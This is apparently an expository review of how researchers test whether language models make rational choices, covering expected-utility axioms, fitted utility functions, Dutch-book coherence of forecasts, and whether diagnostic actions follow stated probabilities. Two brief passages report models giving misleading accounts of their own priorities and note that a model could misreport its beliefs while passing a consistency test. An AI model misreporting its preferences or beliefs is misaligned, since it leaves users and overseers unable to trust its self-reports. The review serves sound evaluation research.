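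Independence means that mixing the same lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These choices violate independence because the second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option. No utility function is consistent with both choices under expected utility. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × U(3,000) < 0.2 × U(4,000), which simplifies to U(3,000) < 0.8 × U(4,000) and contradicts the first.

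Philosophers and economists dispute whether a rational agent must obey all four axioms, but each one gives experimenters a definite pattern to look for.

### Adding a third option

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a different condition from the independence axiom, despite the similar name. The independence axiom applies when the contents of both options change but the agent still chooses between two lotteries, whereas IIA applies when a third option is added. If an agent chooses probabilistically, IIA requires the odds between the first two options to stay the same. Suppose a model picks portfolio A over portfolio B in two runs out of three. If portfolio C is added and the model picks it in 10% of runs, IIA requires the model to pick A in 60% and B in 30%.

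An agent can sometimes reasonably break the rule that adding an option should not change the odds of choosing one existing option over another. A commuter who takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time will probably not drive less if the bus company adds an identical blue bus. If the commuter splits the bus trips evenly between the two buses, the odds of taking the car rather than the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding an option that is plainly worse than both existing ones, which gives the agent no good reason to change the odds.

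### Transitivity when choices are noisy

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers restate transitivity in terms of probabilities. Under *weak stochastic transitivity*, if an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must also pick A over C at least half the time.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested this condition on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They collected 60,000 choices between gambles, including Tversky's, and varied how the prompt expressed the odds and the prizes. They also tested a mixture model, in which the agent draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and answers according to it. An agent can fit the mixture model and still violate the first condition. If it draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally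 often, every draw is transitive, but it picks A over B, B over C and C over A each two-thirds of the time.

Song and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to test each condition against a statistical model that allowed circular preferences. Violations were rare and occurred only in the versions tuned for chat or instructions. This is modest evidence of rationality, because a language model that chose each option with probability one half would also satisfy both conditions.

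### Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

Transitivity only requires a ranking. To put numbers on the options, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a version of the random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each time the agent considers an outcome x, it draws a utility from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and it picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

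P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The agent picks x over y in 84% of runs, and y over z equally often. It should then pick x over z in 98% of runs. The fitted numbers also predict comparisons left out of the fit, so the researcher can hold some back and count how often the function predicts the agent's majority choice.

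### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many sizes of Llama and Qwen, all of which newer models have since replaced. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They generally repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and also swapped the order of the outcomes. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only a sample, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

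They compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so "scale" in their results largely means measured ability. Higher-scoring models were more decisive, and the fitted utility function predicted their choices more accurately. They also produced fewer circles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

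To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options. Some stated the probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others left the model to judge them, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election, which is a lottery over the possible winners. For both kinds, the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. This tests the expected utility formula as a whole, so it can't show which axiom a weaker model breaks. It also assumes that the fitted utilities, which are based on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, are on the same scale as the utilities in the formula. An agent could obey all four axioms without meeting that assumption.

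Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities describe more than answers to A-or-B questions, though they leave many open answers unexplained.

The best-known results concern what the models valued. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. However, a large exchange rate can result from a slight preference. If two curves have the same slope, a tenfold rate means that the difference in utility between one life in each country equals the difference between one life and ten in the same country, which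 a model may barely distinguish.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options were in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split, and it improved the utility function's predictions for many models. But a constant bias towards one letter would produce the same results, because it would decide only close choices. The improvement therefore supports averaging, but doesn't show that the models are expressing indifference.

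### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may no longer fit when the outcomes change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by making the outcomes gradually better or worse. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved version of A to A, should also prefer the improved version to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three less desirable and three more desirable. The instructions gave an example of a suitable change, the difference between a poor-quality generator and an excellent one. Each outcome and its variations formed a seven-step ladder, with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

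Each model configuration compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, with the order reversed in half the trials, for a total of about 420,000 choices. The choices gave 3,000 curves, each showing how often the model picked each of the seven steps of one ladder over one statement. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if it never falls from one step to the next. For example, a curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 0.48.

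Across 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had received only pre-training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode. A more lenient statistical test found an upward trend in 77.2% of curves. The models could tell which steps were better, since they picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder in 97.3% of direct comparisons. Six models ran both with and without reasoning:

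| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with an upward trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

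Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4-Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more consistent.

Reasoning raised the strict score of five of the six models, which fits Tak and colleagues' finding that it improves compliance with the axioms. But it also lowered the share of curves with an upward trend in all six. Flat curves could explain both changes. A model that would always rather save a child from illness than receive any generator produces seven zeros. This curve passes the strict test because it never falls, but it has no upward trend. That preference is sensible, but a model that ignored the generator's quality would pass too. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore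 come from flatter curves instead of better-ordered ones. Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, also has notably flat average curves.

The strict test is also easy to fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only about 60% of curves would pass, so the average score is compatible with fairly rare reversals. Some of these reversals are also consistent with a fitted utility function. In Thurstone's model, suppose B has a mean of 0 and A has a mean of 1, both with a variance of 0.5, while the improved A has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5. The agent then prefers the improved A to A in 56% of runs, but it picks A over B in 84% of runs and the improved A over B in only 80%, so the curve falls even though the model fits perfectly. Ajayi and colleagues observe that most choice frequencies were close to 0 or 1, so small dips of this kind probably don't account for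 all the failures.

The ladders themselves may account for others. In one check, GPT-5.5 looked for confounding changes between neighbouring steps, and the result was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 ladders. Ajayi and colleagues kept these ladders unless they failed another check, but acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be indistinguishable to a model. Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the difference to moral disagreement in the training data, but the two categories contained only four and three ladders respectively.

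### Whether a fitted utility function comes cheap

Ajayi and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, object more generally that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. This isn't true if the options stay as the experimenter described them. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between each pair of ten options would produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts. The random utility model will always return best-fitting numbers, but they would predict the coin tosser's other choices no better than chance.

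The objection holds if the theorist may redescribe the options. A cycle of preferences disappears if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues did not redescribe outcomes this way. They gave each outcome the same utility in every comparison.

However, a model can also fit a utility function perfectly without evaluating the outcomes themselves. It could rank them by how cheerful their descriptions sound, just as a fixed spending rule passes GARP without any information about the goods.

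Some results in *Utility Engineering* count against such a superficial rule. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels and phrasing, or placed the questions after long passages of software code. A preference for cheerful wording might survive translation, but it wouldn't obviously lead a model to value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. However, these tests concern outcomes as originally described. The ladders test whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to altered outcomes, and the evidence that they do is weaker. A model can have almost no circles in its preferences among 500 outcomes and still respond unevenly when one of them improves.

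### Token scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster used simpler options, portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which made 170 combinations. Twelve models, seven of them open-weight, chose between two portfolios at a time by producing a single token, and Buchanan and Foster used the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" as the portfolios' utilities.

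To separate the effect of the portfolio from that of its label or position, the researchers presented each menu a second time with the portfolios swapped. If the score of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 3 in the first presentation and by 1 in the second, the portfolio first labelled "A" has an advantage of 1, which is half the difference between the two gaps. The remaining 2 of the first gap is a bonus for the label "A" or its position.

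They calculated six indices, each with a maximum of 1:

| Index | What a score of 1 means | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with a label from the menu | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000 (Gemma 4 31B and two others) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
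| Transitivity | Its preferences among three portfolios never form a circle | 0.857 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | On a path from a worse portfolio to a better one, it passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IIA | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Two of these indices test something different from the lottery axioms whose names they share. A model passes the completeness test by giving a valid answer, even if it has no stable preference. The continuity test changes the return and the risk gradually, whereas the axiom concerns changes in probability. None of the six indices tests the independence axiom.

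The models did well when one portfolio was clearly better, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But on identical portfolios, ten of the twelve models scored below 0.3 for reflexivity, which means that one label received at least 85% of the probability on average. That is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but position also decided some close choices between different portfolios. Among the open-weight models, position never determined the answer when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it did in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had similar estimated utilities. A choice that is nearly a tie for the model might matter a good deal to a user with a different attitude to risk.

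The low IIA scores exaggerate how much the models' choices change. The index depends on the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios, so it can be low even when the choice hardly changes. If a third option reduces the odds of A over B from 1,000:1 to 100:1, the probability of picking A over B falls only from 99.9% to 99.0%, but the index is 0.18. Decisive models have larger log odds, which leaves more room for such changes. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk preference but with increasingly strong responses to differences in utility. The IIA index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. Similarly, Gemma 4, which has the lowest IIA score, responded most strongly to the portfolios' merits, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest, responded least, so a model's rank on this index partly reflects how indecisive it is.

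### The estimate of risk aversion

To measure each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. The term in brackets is the average squared return, and β measures how strongly the model dislikes risk. They then assumed that the gap between two token scores equals κ times the gap in utility, where κ measures how strongly the model responds. A regression of the score gaps on the differences in return and in average squared return gives both numbers. For the closed models, they estimated β from the choices by maximum likelihood.

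All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a nearly fourfold spread that is large enough to change decisions. For example, a model might choose between a cautious portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. The bold portfolio adds 7 points of return and 1,244 to the average squared return, so a model with a β below 7/1,244, or about 0.0056, would choose it. The estimates imply that Qwen3 8B would pick the bold portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the cautious one.

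The method can recover a preference that researchers have trained into a model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and estimated 0.00456 on portfolio pairs that were not in the training data. With a target of 0.0001, they estimated 0.000087. The fine-tuned models also treated identical portfolios almost equally, so training can remove much of the position bias.

The formula describes ordinary models less accurately. It explained 89–98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps on menus designed to make β easy to estimate, but only 48–71% on randomly drawn menus. When four small models wrote out their reasoning first, β fell for two and rose for two. Position bias grew stronger in all four, so the benefit of reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found in most of their models may not extend to small models prompted in this way.

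The estimates also depended on the wording of the question. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under three wordings. But the β of Ministral 3 8B, the most risk-averse model under the main wording, fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 when the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, a proportionally much larger change than the spread across all twelve models.

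## Coherent probabilities and choices that follow from them

The portfolio experiments gave each model the exact risk and return of every option, but most real decisions come without such figures. A user who asks whether to sell her shares before a possible market fall is also asking how likely the fall is. To answer rationally, the model needs probabilities that are consistent with each other and choices that follow from them.

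### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from inconsistent prices, can treat these probabilities as prices. He sells the model one bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the share rises and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. He collects $1.10 and pays out $1, so he makes 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss is called a Dutch book.

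The probabilities an agent states for a finite list of events are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the stated probabilities, that loses the agent money in every outcome. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under the distribution, so no combination of bets can lose money in every outcome.

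Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. Their measure, the arbitrage profit, is the most that an arbitrageur could be sure of making per dollar staked:

L = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the arbitrageur's stake on that event, which is negative if he bets against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. For any set of stakes, the sum gives his profit in each outcome, and the lowest of these is his guaranteed profit. Finding the stakes that maximize the guaranteed profit is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

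In one example from their data, the model forecast a share's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys a $100 bet on each part, for $40.00 and $38.33, and sells a $100 bet on the whole range for $81.67. If the return lands in the range, he receives $100 and owes $100. If it lands outside, no bet pays out. Either way he keeps $3.34 on total stakes of $300, or about 0.011 per dollar.

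The arbitrage profit is also the smallest number *d* for which the model's probabilities can be made coherent by changing each one by at most *d*. In the example, raising the probability of each part by 0.011 and lowering that of the whole range by 0.011 removes the contradiction.

### Stock forecasts from 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days (a particular share on a particular date) from August to December 2025. Each prompt gave the share's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four bins, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. The four bins can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. With the variations described below, the study made 365,100 queries.

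Most of them went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released shortly before the sample begins. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, and it reached at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because the model reported four decimal places and rounding to that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

The other 14 models were less coherent, including much newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, up to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster that answered 50% to all 14 questions would yield a profit of 0.25, because the arbitrageur could sell it a bet paying 25 cents on each of the four bins, collect 50 cents in total and pay out 25. Andrews and Sarkar left every model on its default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasons by default.

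Accuracy varied far less. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the subject matter. Daily returns are so hard to predict that good forecasters can't score much better than others. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The Brier score also squares errors, so a probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score for that event. Accuracy might vary more on questions where knowledge helps.

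The two rankings still agreed closely (rank correlation 0.91), so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Some of the newer models may have seen the results in training, which could distort their accuracy scores but wouldn't invalidate the coherence test.

### How the questions and the prompt change the result

The arbitrage profit depends on which events the researcher asks about. If Andrews and Sarkar had asked about the two parts of the range in the example but not the whole, they would have found no contradiction, because 0.4000 and 0.3833 are compatible. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it. A profit of zero therefore shows only that the probabilities for the listed events are coherent, and profits from different lists are not comparable.

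The logical links between events matter as well as their number. When the prompts covered two shares, adding questions about both at once ("share A in this bin and share B in that one") raised the profit by 0.0024 on average. In another test, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions at eight and changed only how closely the questions were linked. In the closely linked sets, the answers to some of the joint questions (four with two shares, two with two days) had to add up to the answer to another question. Profit was higher for these sets, by 0.0010 with two shares and 0.0021 with two days.

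Changing the prompt could have larger effects, though Andrews and Sarkar tested this only on GPT-OSS-120B. Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, but users rarely ask related questions together. Giving the model the number of past returns in each bin also helped. Telling it to count them itself and start from those proportions made its answers much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company.

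Irrelevant remarks raised the profit too, in some cases about tenfold. Most of the seven remarks that Andrews and Sarkar tried had a significant effect, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism about the share and from one in which the user professed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". The gut feeling plausibly raises the profit by pulling every answer towards 70%. If it appears in the prompt for an event and again in the prompt for the opposite event, both probabilities may rise and add up to more than 100%.

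Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly.

### Coherent but wrong

A Dutch book test needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on questions that nobody can yet answer. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, they found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008. But without an answer key, the test cannot detect false beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with one another, so no Dutch book exists against it.

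Real models can come close to this. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested small open-weight models on groups of related statements, some about real places and people and some about invented ones. Qwen2.5-7B had a median arbitrage profit of 0.0001, but it also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most statements, so part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence.

Training a model for coherence alone carries a similar risk. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model four times with a penalty for contradictory probabilities. The contradictions almost disappeared, but in two of the runs the model fell to chance level on simple reasoning questions. It had become coherent in trivial ways, such as answering 50% to everything. When Dragonevskiy added a penalty for wrong answers on statements known to be true or false, eight of ten runs avoided this collapse.

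### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had earlier tested whether consistency predicts accuracy on questions about world events, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They checked ten specific rules rather than searching for every contradiction in a set of answers. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B). They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and asked the models about each event separately.

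Paleka and colleagues also measured arbitrage profit differently from Andrews and Sarkar, by imagining a market whose prices respond to trades on a logarithmic scale. Their measure therefore gives more weight to contradictions involving probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums miss 1 by 0.1, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for each. Paleka and colleagues' measure is 0.01 for the first forecaster and 0.057 for the second. The extra weight seems reasonable, since an error of a few percentage points matters more when the stated chance is 1% than when it is 50%.

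The models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. In 58% of cases on the questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini broke the negation rule by at least as much as the 0.5 and 0.6 pair does.

Across forecasters, lower arbitrage profit was correlated with better Brier scores, at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on those from news articles. The correlations varied widely between rules. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional probability rule, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. One reason may be that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

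Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program prompted GPT-4o-mini with several related questions, calculated the consistent probabilities that an arbitrageur would bet on, and returned the corrected forecast. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rule used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency under other rules.

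This result is compatible with the guarantee that the arbitrageur's probabilities score better than the originals whatever happens, because the guarantee covers only the total score for the group of questions. If a forecaster gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, a correction to 0.45 and 0.55 improves the total logarithmic score in either case. But if the event happens, the correction has worsened the forecast for the event itself, which is the one the user asked for. Improving consistency by making forecasts more accurate looks more promising. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the results of past forecasts also made it more consistent by Paleka and colleagues' measure, though the training did not target consistency.

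### Testing whether actions follow from stated beliefs

A model could state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this and applies it to medical diagnosis. In one session, a model reads a patient's details and states the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In another, it reads the same details and chooses whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. The researchers also know whether each patient had the condition.

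The right action depends on the model's utility function as well as its beliefs. Ruling out an illness at a probability of 30% may be sensible if a false alarm is very harmful, but reckless if a missed case is fatal. Yamin and colleagues therefore test two conditions that must hold for any utility function over actions and the patient's true state.

One condition is that the stated probability contains everything the model's actions reveal about the patient. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and rules out illness in the other 60. If 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60, the model distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones even though it gave them all the same probability. No utility function can explain this, because an agent that cares only about its action and the patient's true state would use the patient's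 details only to form its probability.

A model can meet this condition even if its probabilities are badly wrong. If they guide its actions, its choices will not separate the ill from the healthy among patients with the same stated probability. The test can, however, wrongly reject a model that acts on its stated probabilities but has different priorities for different patients. For example, a model might give more weight to missing an illness in old people and also underestimate how much age raises the risk. Its extra diagnoses among the old would then look as if they were based on information left out of its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues exclude such priorities by assumption, because a utility function that could vary freely with the patient's details would explain any behaviour.

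The other condition is that actions respond to beliefs. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better for a sick patient. The researchers sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and look for any set of relative values for the three actions that makes the choices shift steadily in one direction. They do not decide in advance which actions are relatively better for a sick patient.

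Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the condition on hidden information, though often by a small margin. Knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Choices shifted clearly in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the second condition.

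A model that passes both conditions behaves just like some approximately rational agent that holds the stated belief. This doesn't prove that the model holds that belief, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

They also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. For example, the probability of heart disease should equal the average of its probabilities for patients with and without some further symptom, weighted by the probability of having or not having that symptom. The models' probabilities violated this rule by considerably more than those of a simple statistical model, and models whose actions matched their stated beliefs well were not necessarily more coherent. Coherence therefore needs to be tested separately from whether actions follow from the stated probabilities.

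### Fitting the costs of errors

In a follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) took the stated probabilities as given and estimated a utility function from the same models' choices. They assumed that a model assigns separate losses to a false alarm, a missed illness and deferring, and tends to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

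In this example, a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If a patient has a 30% chance of illness, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected loss of diagnosing it falls to 0.4, which makes diagnosis the best choice.

The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one under its stated probability and a given set of costs. For the last column, the researchers added the model's stated probability to the prompt, collected new decisions, and fitted the costs again.

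| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

A single set of penalties for errors accounts for most of the choices, but the models described these penalties poorly. They exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm, so a user who asks a model about its priorities may get a misleading answer.

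The fitted costs are less informative when a model hardly varies its actions. In some tasks the models nearly always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour whatever probabilities they state. In such cases, a high match is weak evidence that the probabilities guided the choices.

Another result raises doubts about treating beliefs and preferences as separate parts of a model. When the researchers put the true probability in the prompt, a rational agent should have updated its belief and left its costs unchanged, but the models also began to act as if deferring had become more costly. Predictions that changed only the belief failed to forecast how much the true probability would help, correlating at −0.26 with the actual benefit. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also used the new costs.

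### One belief and one utility function for all choices

All these tests rely on the probabilities that a model states. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a condition that can be tested using only choices. It applies to an agent that repeatedly divides a budget between assets, each of which pays out in a different state of the world. The condition holds if and only if there is one set of probabilities and one utility function for money under which every purchase has the highest expected utility possible within the budget. The utility function must be concave, meaning that the agent never seeks risk for its own sake.

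Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains the idea behind such conditions. An agent of this kind buys more payout for one state than for another only if it considers that state more likely or faces a lower price for it. Suppose a model has 30 points to spend on two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $1 if it stays dry.

| Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
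|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The model buys more rain tickets than dry tickets even when rain tickets cost twice as much, which makes sense only if it assigns rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. When the prices are equal, it buys more dry tickets. That makes sense only if it assigns dry weather at least as high a probability as rain, so no single set of probabilities can explain both purchases.

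The purchases nevertheless satisfy GARP. When both prices were 1, the model could have afforded the bundle of 11 and 8, but at the other prices it could not have afforded the bundle of 14 and 16, which would have cost 44 points. Some utility function over bundles therefore accounts for both purchases, but no utility function that combines a single belief with a concave utility for money does.

The general condition compares quantities across purchases in a way that makes the unknown beliefs cancel out. At the best affordable bundle, the probability of a state times the extra utility of another dollar in that state, u′, is proportional to the ticket's price. Dividing these equations by one another in the example gives

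[u′(11) / u′(8)] × [u′(16) / u′(14)] = (2/1) × (1/1) = 2

Under a concave utility function, an extra dollar is worth no more to someone who already has more dollars, so both fractions on the left are at most 1 and their product cannot be 2. Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this to any number of states and purchases. Whenever the probabilities cancel in a chain of such comparisons, the product of the corresponding price ratios must be at most 1. A linear program can check the axiom efficiently.

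Andrews proposes a graded version, similar to the CCEI. It multiplies the larger quantity in each comparison by a factor e and reports the largest e that removes the contradiction. In the example this is 14/16, or 0.875, because multiplying the 16 dry tickets by 0.875 gives 14, which is no longer more than the 14 rain tickets.

People often fail the stricter test of consistency with expected utility. In Echenique, Imai and Saito's *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, most subjects made choices that fitted some utility function. They also responded to price changes in the direction expected utility predicts, but too weakly to be consistent with it.

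A rational agent can fail the test. The owner of an outdoor café may need money more on rainy days, and she could sensibly make both purchases in the example if her need changes with the weather in the right way. Echenique and Saito give a weaker condition that allows for such differences. Their main condition also excludes aversion to unknown odds, which some economists consider reasonable.

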